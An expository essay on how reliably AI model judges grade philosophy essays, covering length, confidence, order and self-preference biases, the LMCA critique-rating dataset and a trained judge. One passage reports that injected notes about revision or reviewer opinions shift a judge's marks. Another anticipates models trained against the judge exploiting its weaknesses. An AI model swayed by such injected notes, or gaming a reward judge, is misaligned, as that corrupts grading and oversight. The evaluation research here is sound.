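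The test closest to philosophy suggests that this difference matters. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 prompts for argumentative essays on social topics. They rewrote each answer three times, once in informal English, once in the style of a non-native speaker and once with grammar errors. Two models marked every version out of 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, writing style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

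| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The programming answers lost almost nothing, and the maths answers lost little. Apparently the judges relied more on style when they couldn't check the answer, despite the instruction to ignore style.

Jadhav and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For Llama's penalty for informal language, d is 4.25, far above the 0.8 usually considered large. It is that high mainly because the penalty was so consistent, at about two points for nearly every essay. A small part of the penalty may be fair, since slang can make an argument less precise. Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current models or with philosophy essays.

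### Confidence and borrowed authority

Model judges often don't change their verdict when a claim is reworded to sound more certain. In Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims, judges changed their verdict after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all". They did so after only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge and 23.5% of those that added a word such as "substantially". At those rates, a judge would usually give the same verdict if "probably" were changed to "unquestionably" in the paragraph about lying.

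Other judges have rewarded confidence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compares hedged and confident answers to job interview questions. All seven models scored the confident answers higher, by between 0.41 and 1.30 points. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, giving confident answers 3.74 and hedged ones 2.44. Some of the confident answers may have deserved their higher scores. In one pair, the hedged candidate enjoys "finding efficient solutions", while the confident one more specifically describes breaking problems into parts and applying efficient algorithms. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the older models it tested also marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even though the hedging didn't affect whether the answers were correct.

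A bias toward confident tone could be especially harmful in philosophy, where a careful student often has good reason to write "probably". A judge that penalizes this hedging will give her a lower mark than a classmate who claims to have refuted utilitarianism with a one-page argument.

Citing authorities seems to raise marks less than one might expect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made small changes to answers to 4,500 questions, mostly about science, maths and general knowledge. The table gives the average effect on Llama 3.1 8B's marks out of 10.

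| Change to the answer | Change in the mark |
|---|---|
| Adding plausible academic citations | +0.02 |
| Adding a few explanatory or linking phrases | +0.16 |
| Adding a few scholarly words | +0.17 |
| Adding a note that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| Adding a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 |
| Adding a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

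The citations made almost no difference, but the judge treated the unsupported claim that someone had revised the answer as true. It also lowered the mark when the note about reviewers was favourable, perhaps because the note resembled an attempt to influence the grading. Favourable changes raised marks from the stronger GPT-4.1 by only 0.02 points on average, but unfavourable ones still lowered them by 0.36. An instructor can prevent this influence by deleting any remarks about the essay's author, history or reception before giving it to the model.

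### Why studies disagree about length

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no length bias. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice was below 0.011. This may not contradict Soumik, because the answers differed in content as well as length. A judge biased toward length could still have a correlation near zero if the longer answers were worse on average, and even a fair judge should have had a positive one if they were better. Norman and colleagues warn against applying the result to other tasks and rubrics.

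Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of its four judges favoured longer responses and the fourth did not.

The choice of baseline explains another apparent conflict. The OpRaise models rewarded length, while the models in Mathew and colleagues' study gave short school essays higher marks than human graders did. Suppose people give a 150-word essay 2 out of 6 and a 450-word essay 5, and a model gives them 3 and 4. The model gives the longer essay a higher mark, but it also marks the short one higher than people do. Central tendency bias would produce this pattern wherever human graders reward length. The examiners in the OpRaise study didn't reward length, so any reward from the models showed up as a bias toward long essays.

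### Correcting for length

A department could try to remove the effect of length with a regression. It plots the judge's marks against the essays' lengths, fits a line, and adjusts each mark:

corrected mark = mark − slope × (length − average length)

If marks rise by one point per 1,000 words and the average essay is 2,000 words long, correcting for length lowers a 2,500-word essay from 7.5 to 7.0 and raises a 1,500-word essay from 6.5 to 7.0. This is fair if the longer essay's extra 1,000 words were padding. But if they answered two more objections, the correction removes the credit for those answers.

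The judge's marks alone can't show whether longer essays score higher because they are better or because the judge favours length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved this for comparisons between texts. Suppose a long essay beats a short one 73% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model means its score is about 1 higher. The long essay may be better by 1, or the essays may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Any mixture of the two fits the results equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help Xu, Zeng and colleagues determine which was right. A correction therefore has to assume that length and quality are unrelated.

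Where that assumption is roughly true, the correction works well. On a set of test pairs that deliberately included worse answers that looked attractive, adjusting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86%, though Xu, Zeng and colleagues had to use the right answers to fit the adjustment. On a set of news summaries where longer ones tended to be better, the method found 52% of the best summaries without the length correction and 43% with it. In their simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Philosophy essays could easily be past that threshold, since an essay that answers more objections is usually longer.

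If human marks are available, the regression can include them alongside length to estimate the effect of length among essays that people rated equally. But if the marks are unreliable, the estimate will still attribute to length some of the effect of quality that the marks missed. And if the instructors also reward length, the correction won't remove their bias.

The department can measure the effect of length more directly by having the judge compare a text with a padded version of it. The two versions are equal in quality, so if the judge prefers the longer one 73% of the time, the effect of length must be about 1 in log-odds. The department can then subtract this amount from the judge's other verdicts, provided that the padding resembles the extra length in real essays.

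Controlling the length of the texts can also favor judges that prefer short answers. RewardBench, a widely used test of model judges, was designed so that correct answers would not be longer than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that a judge that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

### The order of the essays

A judge that compares two essays may favour one because of the order in which they appear. Norman and colleagues tested for this by showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost exactly half the time, but GPT-5.4 favoured one position 58% of the time and the small Qwen 3 8B did so 69% of the time. Qwen's verdict almost never changed when it was given the same pair again, so repeating the comparison would not have revealed the problem.

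Soumik found almost no order bias when models compared identical answers and could declare a tie. This held even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured one position 62.5% of the time in Norman and colleagues' test. But a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers. Order probably matters more when two different essays are almost equally good, as many in a class are. Evaluators usually correct for order bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the two verdicts contradict each other.

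### Do models favour their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a model from the same family wrote. It is hard to measure because a model's own text may really be better.

*Play Favorites* (2025) compares model judges' ratings with human ratings of the same texts and finds that GPT and Claude models overrated texts from their own model families. Controlling for length barely changed the result, so length bias alone doesn't explain this self-preference. Rubrics may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Pombal and colleagues, which found that judges favored their own family even when they used a rubric.

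One possible explanation is that judges favour text that is predictable to them, and a model's own sentences are very predictable to it. A student who has ChatGPT polish her prose might then get a better mark from a GPT judge than an equally good student who writes alone. The high marks that AI graders gave ChatGPT's baccalauréat essay in the France 3 test fit this explanation, but they could also reflect a general bias toward polished prose.

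### No More Marking's judges and human graders

No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, began using AI judges in 2025. *The black box of AI assessment*, published in April 2026 by two of the company's directors, Christodoulou and Wheadon, describes what these judges seem to reward in children's writing. The AI judges agreed with human judges on which piece was better 82 to 83% of the time, compared with about 85% between two people. The AI judges' scores also rose with the children's age along the curve that earlier research predicts. Most of the large disagreements between AI and human judges occurred because a person had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. Christodoulou and Wheadon write that they can't find a way to game the AI judges.

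This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a length bias. Older children write longer pieces, so a program that only counted words would also give scores that rise with age and might often agree with human judges. In another dataset, Chen and colleagues predicted 67% of people's choices between two chatbot answers from surface features alone. Christodoulou and Wheadon raise the possibility of a judge that only measures length, but they report no test with padded texts. They plan to try deliberate attacks, and for now people still see every piece of writing twice.

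Human graders' shared biases also affect the three-version test, because it uses instructors' marks to decide what each version deserves. If the instructors also give the padded paragraph 0.8 points more, the model's measured bias is zero. To avoid this, the department could show the instructors the plain and padded versions side by side and ask what the padding adds to the argument.

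## Grading single philosophical arguments against a detailed rubric

When a grader misjudges a whole essay, it is often hard to tell which part caused the mistake. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset for a smaller task, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item pairs a short text defending a claim, the position, with an argument against it, the critique. Experts rate the critique, and a model judge scores well if its ratings are close to theirs. Most essays that researchers have used to compare models with instructors came from subjects other than philosophy, but LMCA is largely philosophical. Its topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind and decision theory, along with politics and the risks of AI.

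### Arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA depends on the premise that philosophical arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but the two sides often agree about which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Cooper and colleagues add that an argument is easier to grade in context, because its force depends on what the other side has said. They also say that grading one quality at a time sometimes helps.

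The premise has limits when a position rests entirely on a disputed view, such as that God exists, and the critique simply denies that view. The rater then has to take a side. In a less obvious case, the position is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, roughly the idea that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so the choice didn't make that child worse off. Many people find such views plausible at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. A rater who takes the critique at face value will rate it higher than one who has those objections in mind. Cooper and colleagues tried to find a middle ground between these two approaches, but did not always agree on what it was.

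The positions came from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult critiques, Cooper and colleagues had models write many of them, had the best model judges rate them, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed most. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Some of the weak critiques are therefore in the dataset because a judge had overrated them, which affects what the results mean.

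### The seven dimensions

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The last column shows the weight Cooper and colleagues give each dimension when they compare a model's ratings with an expert's.

| Dimension | Meaning of a score of 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the claims under attack are false | 0.2, jointly with strength |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks | 0.2, jointly with centrality |
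| Correctness | Every statement in the critique is true | 0.1 |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what the critique means | 0.1 |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument | 0.05 |
| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point | 0.05 |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise very good | 0.5 |

The scores for centrality and strength have a more exact meaning than "good" or "needs improvement". Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X only half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores is 1/6, and the probability of Z falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%. The product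 measures how much the critique should reduce the confidence of a reader who had found the position convincing.

Raters can agree on this product and still disagree on its parts. For example, four experts rated a critique of a position that defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The position defends it partly because it lets people vote honestly without thinking about tactics. The critique describes a voter, Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose but worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she has to think about tactics.

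| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden gave the critique the same overall rating, but their strength ratings differed by 0.27. The critique can be read as an attack on the claim that approval voting removes tactical voting, in which case it succeeds almost completely but addresses only part of the case for approval voting. It can also be read as an attack on the voting system's merits, which makes it more central but less successful. It is unclear from the text which reading is right, so Cooper and colleagues don't try to resolve such differences and score models only on the product of centrality and strength.

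The rubric also gives no credit for strength to an appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject dualism", or to a remark that anyone defending the position would already know, such as that a policy could have downsides. Saying that a claim is unjustified earns little unless the claim is suspect or the critic explains what is wrong with it. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position should get a very low rating, so a critic can't succeed by choosing the reading that is easier to refute.

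Correctness is separate from strength because a critique can be true but useless, or can refute a position while making a false statement. To get the overall rating, raters start with the product of centrality and strength, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation written in confused prose might get only 0.5.

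### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position tries to close the gap between "is" and "ought", the supposed impossibility of deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid and, according to the position, both premises are factual. A short critique accepts the validity but objects that premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'". Three experts rated this critique 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

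The critique is wrong because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to do. A historian who writes that Aristotle defended slavery hasn't defended it himself. The problem is premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true and some of them are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do those things, which is a moral claim. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same three experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.00. A defender of the position could reply that premise 2 doesn't mention morality and could be true of someone with no moral beliefs, but the argument only works if Aunt Dahlia has some.

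Opus 4 nearly identified the mistake. It noted that premise 1 is grammatically descriptive and that the "ought" belongs to the content of the belief, which is why the critique fails. But it then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim and called this a well-known fallacy. Hidden moral premises are a common fault in such arguments, and Opus 4 seems to have recognized the pattern without checking which premise was at fault. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

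Cooper and colleagues measure the size of such an error with a weighted loss:

loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

Each gap is the absolute difference between the expert's rating and the model's. The table shows this calculation for the critique of premise 1, using ratings by Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset.

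| Part | Cooper | Opus 4 | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1.0 × 0.0 = 0.0 | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

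This error was about three times Opus 4's average loss of 0.242. When an expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss is instead half the overall gap plus half the clarity gap, because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't say much about its strength.

Cooper's own rating of 0 for correctness looks too low. Under the rubric, a 0 means that every statement in the critique is false. But the critique opens by saying that the argument is valid and does not derive an "ought" from an "is", and the successful critique of premise 2 opens with the same sentence and has a correctness rating of 1.00. A rating of 0.5 would have reduced Opus 4's loss to 0.68, still very large. Experts can apply even a detailed rubric carelessly, and Cooper and colleagues report that large disagreements about correctness often arose because raters had only eyeballed the share of true statements.

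### How closely the experts agreed

Three other experts rated enough of the same critiques as Cooper for a comparison. The table gives the average weighted loss against Cooper's first ratings for these experts and for GPT-5, the best model in the paper.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

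GPT-5's loss was 28% to 50% larger than the experts'. GPT-5 was a 2025 model, and Cooper and colleagues already thought the top models were getting close to expert performance.

In the test with 52 critiques and four to six raters, the raters' average loss against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before any discussion, while GPT-5's was 0.169. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the raters' losses fell to between 0.058 and 0.069. The raters were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. Still, the comparison favours the experts, because each of them contributed to the final average and could defend a rating in the meetings, while GPT-5 could do neither.

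Most of the large initial disagreements arose because the experts interpreted the position or the critique differently, or differed on how much detail a refutation needs. Three disagreements remained large at the end. In one, the experts still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the position that lack of money doesn't make people unfree, because only active interference by others does. The critique was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if the government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The experts disagreed about how compelling this example was, and their overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

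The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the raters had to decide whether such a person would learn anything new from the critique. They scored the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

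Cooper gave the lowest rating in the case about freedom. A model that rated that critique 0.75 would have agreed with three of the four experts but had a large error when scored against Cooper alone. This matters because the model rankings used Cooper's ratings as the standard. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and provided 65% of all the ratings. Most critiques had no second expert rating to show that a different rating was reasonable.

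The other raters are also a small group of collaborators who share a rubric and many interests. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges. This probably removed some mistakes, but if a model's bad argument ever persuaded Cooper, rechecking would have made those models look better than they were. In the 52-critique test, Cooper found that most of the benefit came from looking again and little from seeing the models' judgments.

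### Scores in the 2025 paper

The paper's other measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, doesn't depend on how generous a judge is. It compares two critiques of the same position. If an expert rates them 0.45 and 0.43, a judge gets an error of 0.02 for ranking them in the wrong order, 0.01 for rating them equally, and zero for ranking them correctly. A judge that ranked the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument above the good one would get an error of 1.00 against Cooper's ratings. The final figure averages the errors over all pairs for each position, then over positions.

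Cooper and colleagues had a good reason for measuring order, because an uncertain judge can lower its squared error by staying near the middle of the scale. Suppose the true ratings are all 0 or 1 and a judge picks the right side 80% of the time. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8, even though it picks the right side equally often. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3.

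The table shows some of the paper's results. Lower is better in both columns.

| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

Random ratings should get half the pairs wrong, so their error of 0.173 implies that the two critiques in a pair differed by about 0.35 on average. GPT-5's error was about 23% of that. It still made many mistakes, but far fewer than guessing would have, and they tended to be on pairs whose critiques were nearly equal. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.02 on either side, so GPT-5's lead over the next few models could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano did no better than guessing.

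### The 2026 release and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The team, now at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, released a larger version of LMCA in August 2026. Its scores are not comparable with those in the paper.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |
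| Main measure | Ranking error and weighted loss, lower is better | Correlation × 100, higher is better |
| Estimated ceiling | – | About 85 |

According to the research group Epoch AI, the new score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Like any correlation, it doesn't measure whether the model's ratings are too generous.

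The ceiling is below 100 because the experts' ratings contain errors that no model could predict. Even a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings can't exceed the square root of their reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72. On the same assumptions, a second expert as reliable as these ratings would score about 72, so a model could match a human without reaching 85. The reliability of 0.72 is much higher than the 0.43 for one grader in Han and Huang's study of argumentative essays. Part of the difference may be due to the mix of critiques, since graders agree more easily when some critiques are worthless and others are decisive.

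Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine LMCA with two other tests. ACCoRD measures whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it considers A at least as likely as A and B together. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has predicted the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with copies of itself. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each. If a perfect model scored 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, its index score would be

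0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 ± 2.1. The index also includes ACCoRD and DTBench, which together can add at most 40 points, so this score implies only that Opus 5 scored at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 on LMCA. Models were close to perfect on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. The best models were still well below the ceiling on LMCA, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach it in about a year.

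The best general model is not always the best judge of arguments. Fable 5 did better than other Anthropic models on many outside tests but not on the index. Anthropic collaborated on the index, and one of its models led it, so a comparison by outsiders with new raters would be useful.

The team built these tests because it hopes models will help people reason about the risks of AI, where experiments and proofs are often unavailable. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that better reasoning of this kind would instead make misaligned models more dangerous.

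### A judge trained on expert ratings

Asking a model to write out its reasoning several times and averaging the results is slow, and the ratings vary from one attempt to the next. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a cheaper method that uses Qwen 3.6-27B, a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters. The model reads the position, the critique and the instructions, then rates the critique with one digit from 0 to 9, without any reasoning. The researchers use the probability it assigns to each digit. If it puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the rating is

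0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

The same critique always gets the same rating, because no random choice is involved.

The researchers trained the judge on critiques with expert ratings, adjusting a small set of added parameters. They pushed its probabilities toward a bell curve around the expert's rating. If they had trained only the average of its predictions to match that rating, the model could have predicted a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve also penalises near misses only lightly, since the expert could easily have chosen the neighbouring digit.

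Before training, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher without reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100). Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 more, lowering its error from 0.065 to 0.050. Reasoning had little consistent effect on the models in the 2025 paper, so newer models may be better at using it on philosophical arguments, though one small test isn't enough to establish that.

The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways, and training improved the judge on the test critiques every time. The trained judge closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main runs made three passes through the training data. In a follow-up on one split, the error on test critiques fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve. The longer run used only 262 training critiques,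 which is encouraging for a subject like philosophy, where expert ratings are scarce, although this is one run on one split.

Ratings changed most for worthless critiques, those the expert had rated 0.1 or less. The table gives the results from one of the test sets.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
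|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The 29% and 10% figures correspond to about 17 critiques and four, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The difference fits the idea that fluent, confident prose misled the model. But some of the model-written critiques were in the dataset because other judges had overrated them, so they may have been harder to grade correctly for reasons other than style. The untrained judge also scored the human-written critiques far too generously, averaging 0.62 where the expert gave 0.1 or less, so most of its error had nothing to do with who wrote the critique.

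### Did the judge learn content or style?

The trained judge must have learned something about what separates better critiques from worse ones, because its ranking error fell. Harsher grading alone could explain why it stopped giving worthless critiques 0.9, but it wouldn't reduce the ranking error, because lowering every rating leaves the order unchanged.

The judge could still have learned a shortcut. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge that only recognized their style would often rank critiques correctly. They warned in the 2025 paper that getting a good score in such meaningless ways may not be difficult.

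The researchers tested the trained judge on reworded critiques and Mandarin translations. It kept its advantage on the reworded critiques, and the ratings hardly changed, so it hadn't just memorized the original wording. The Mandarin results were mixed after three passes, and the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five divisions. In the run with twelve passes, the error in Mandarin was 0.055, almost the same as in English.

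These tests rule out a shortcut based on particular phrases, but not shortcuts based on features that rewording and translation preserve. A long critique usually stays long, and one that gives an example or names a specific premise still does so in Mandarin. Such features often accompany good arguments without making them good. Many student essays, for example, contain long objections that are irrelevant.

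Using only critiques that people wrote would remove the clue about authorship. If the trained Qwen judge no longer outperformed the original model on those critiques, the trained judge had mostly learned to spot machine-written prose.

A stricter test would change the content and keep the style. The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument targets premise 1. Changing "1" to "2" would make it target the right premise without changing its length, tone or structure, though it would still explain too little to deserve full marks. A judge that relies on style would rate the two versions equally. Many such pairs on topics absent from the training data would show much more about what the judge had learned than another set of paraphrases.

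The trained judge's scores could also be used as a reward for training models to write arguments. Its developers expect those models to find weaknesses in the judge, which may have many even if it has passed tests on ordinary critiques.

### What short critiques can show about whole essays

Many moves in an essay resemble LMCA's critiques. An objection critiques the thesis, and a reply critiques the objection. For example, the student who wrote about promises to the dead answered the objection about a friend's secret betrayal by saying that we might still find out. Instructors using Harrell's rubric could disagree about how good that reply was.

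LMCA's rubric gives the instructors more guidance. The reply is central, because the objection depends on the betrayal being relevantly like a wrong to the dead. But the objector can repair the example by stipulating that nobody will ever discover the betrayal, and under the rubric, such an obvious repair lowers a critique's strength. The instructors might still choose 0.2 and 0.4, since Cooper and colleagues found ratings in the middle of the scale hard to justify precisely. Their disagreement would then be about how much one identified weakness matters.

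Rating a short critique took Cooper and colleagues about 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that rate, an instructor would need between 40 minutes and two hours to rate the arguments alone in an essay with four objections and four replies. A model judge could rate them in seconds, so a department might have it rate each objection and reply separately, then have instructors read the ones with surprising ratings.

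But an essay's quality depends on more than the quality of its individual arguments. LMCA gives the judge a position and a critique with clear boundaries, while an essay grader first has to find the arguments, and students often leave premises unstated. A student may also use "harm" in one sense on page two and another on page six, which a judge that sees each paragraph separately will miss. Nor is "single issue" a virtue in an essay, which often should discuss several independent objections.

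A department also cannot grade an essay by how well its thesis survives the best critique. A thesis that nobody would dispute survives any critique, while an ambitious essay on free will may face a powerful objection that its author has explained better than any critic. Instructors reward students for choosing a worthwhile question, ordering the discussion well and reaching an honest conclusion, none of which can be judged from a single critique.

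Researchers could test directly whether skill on LMCA carries over to essays. Several philosophy instructors and about 20 model judges would mark the same set of essays, and the researchers would check whether the judges with higher LMCA scores agree better with the instructors. Stronger models tend to do better on almost every test, so the researchers would also need to compare LMCA with a general measure of ability. If LMCA predicted the essay results no better than a mathematics test did, a high LMCA score would be little reason to trust a model to grade philosophy essays.

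## Whether graders recognize originality and insight

LMCA's seven dimensions don't include originality, so a critique can get a top rating for restating a refutation that every specialist knows. Instructors often want more from an A essay. But a grader who calls an essay original may be praising any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

### New to the student, new to the field, or insightful

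An idea can be new to the student, who worked it out without reading it anywhere, or new to the field, meaning no philosopher has published it. Even an old idea can be valuable as an insight that reorganizes a problem, for example by showing that both sides share an assumption they could drop.

Suppose the student who wrote about promises to the dead had argued that the broken promise wronged her grandfather as he was when he was alive, because it was already true then that his wish would come to nothing, although nobody knew it. George Pitcher defended a similar view in 1984, so the idea isn't new to the field, but it may be new to her. It is also insightful, because she no longer has to explain how anyone can harm a person who doesn't exist. The claim that we can wrong only those dead people who were left-handed is worthless, even though it is probably new to the field.

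A grader can judge how insightful an idea is by thinking about the problem. She has to know the literature to tell whether the idea is new to the field. She can tell whether it is new to the student only if she knows what the student has read, heard in class or asked a chatbot.

### Originality in rubrics

Rubrics often leave unclear whether they reward originality or insight. The Washington points grid treats novelty as a bonus, so a paper can get full marks without it. The powerful idea that earns an A under the Arizona rubric may be an old one. The *Rubric for philosophy courses at APU-SAS* separates the two more clearly. It requires an insightful argument for an A, but originality only for the "outstanding" level above that. A student can show originality through an original thesis or by applying familiar arguments in a new domain.

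Originality is one of five criteria at the International Philosophy Olympiad, where high-school students write an essay in four hours in a foreign language. The others are relevance, understanding, persuasive power and coherence. Pfister, in *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad*, tells jurors that an original essay develops the author's own thoughts instead of repeating textbooks, and that it doesn't need a novel claim. The ideas should be new to the student, but the essays are anonymous and jurors don't know what each student has studied. A student who argues for radical skepticism about knowledge may have arrived at it independently or learned it in an epistemology course. Pfister therefore doubts that the criterion belongs in the competition. Weighting the criteria equally would add another problem, because an original essay with no philosophical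 understanding could get the same mark as a knowledgeable one with no original viewpoint.

The competition's rule for disagreements between assessors can also hurt unusual essays. According to the regulations in FISP's *International Philosophy Olympiad*, four assessors mark each essay out of 10. If their marks differ by more than three points, two more assessors mark it, and the organizers ignore the highest and lowest of the six marks. Suppose an essay gets 10, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6. The average of all six is 7, the usual threshold for the next stage. Without the 10 and one of the 6s, the average is 6.5. The rule protects an unusual essay from one hostile reader, but it also discards the mark of a reader who saw something in it that the others missed.

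### How well people judge originality

Pfister calls originality the most subjective of the five criteria, but says jurors reportedly disagree most about philosophical understanding. Pfister gives no figures for either claim, so the evidence on agreement has to come from other fields.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collected 6,410 papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and rated by reviewers for both technical and empirical novelty. Only 3,535 of the papers (55%) had novelty ratings that were all within one point of each other. This test is strict because it combines the two kinds of rating, so a paper with a new method and routine experiments could fail it even if its reviewers agreed perfectly.

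*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports another comparison, in which two experts saw 50 pairs of computer science research questions and judged which question in each pair was less obvious. One question came from a published paper and the other from GPT-5.5. The experts agreed on 60% of the pairs. But both usually chose the published question, so chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, and kappa was only 0.21.

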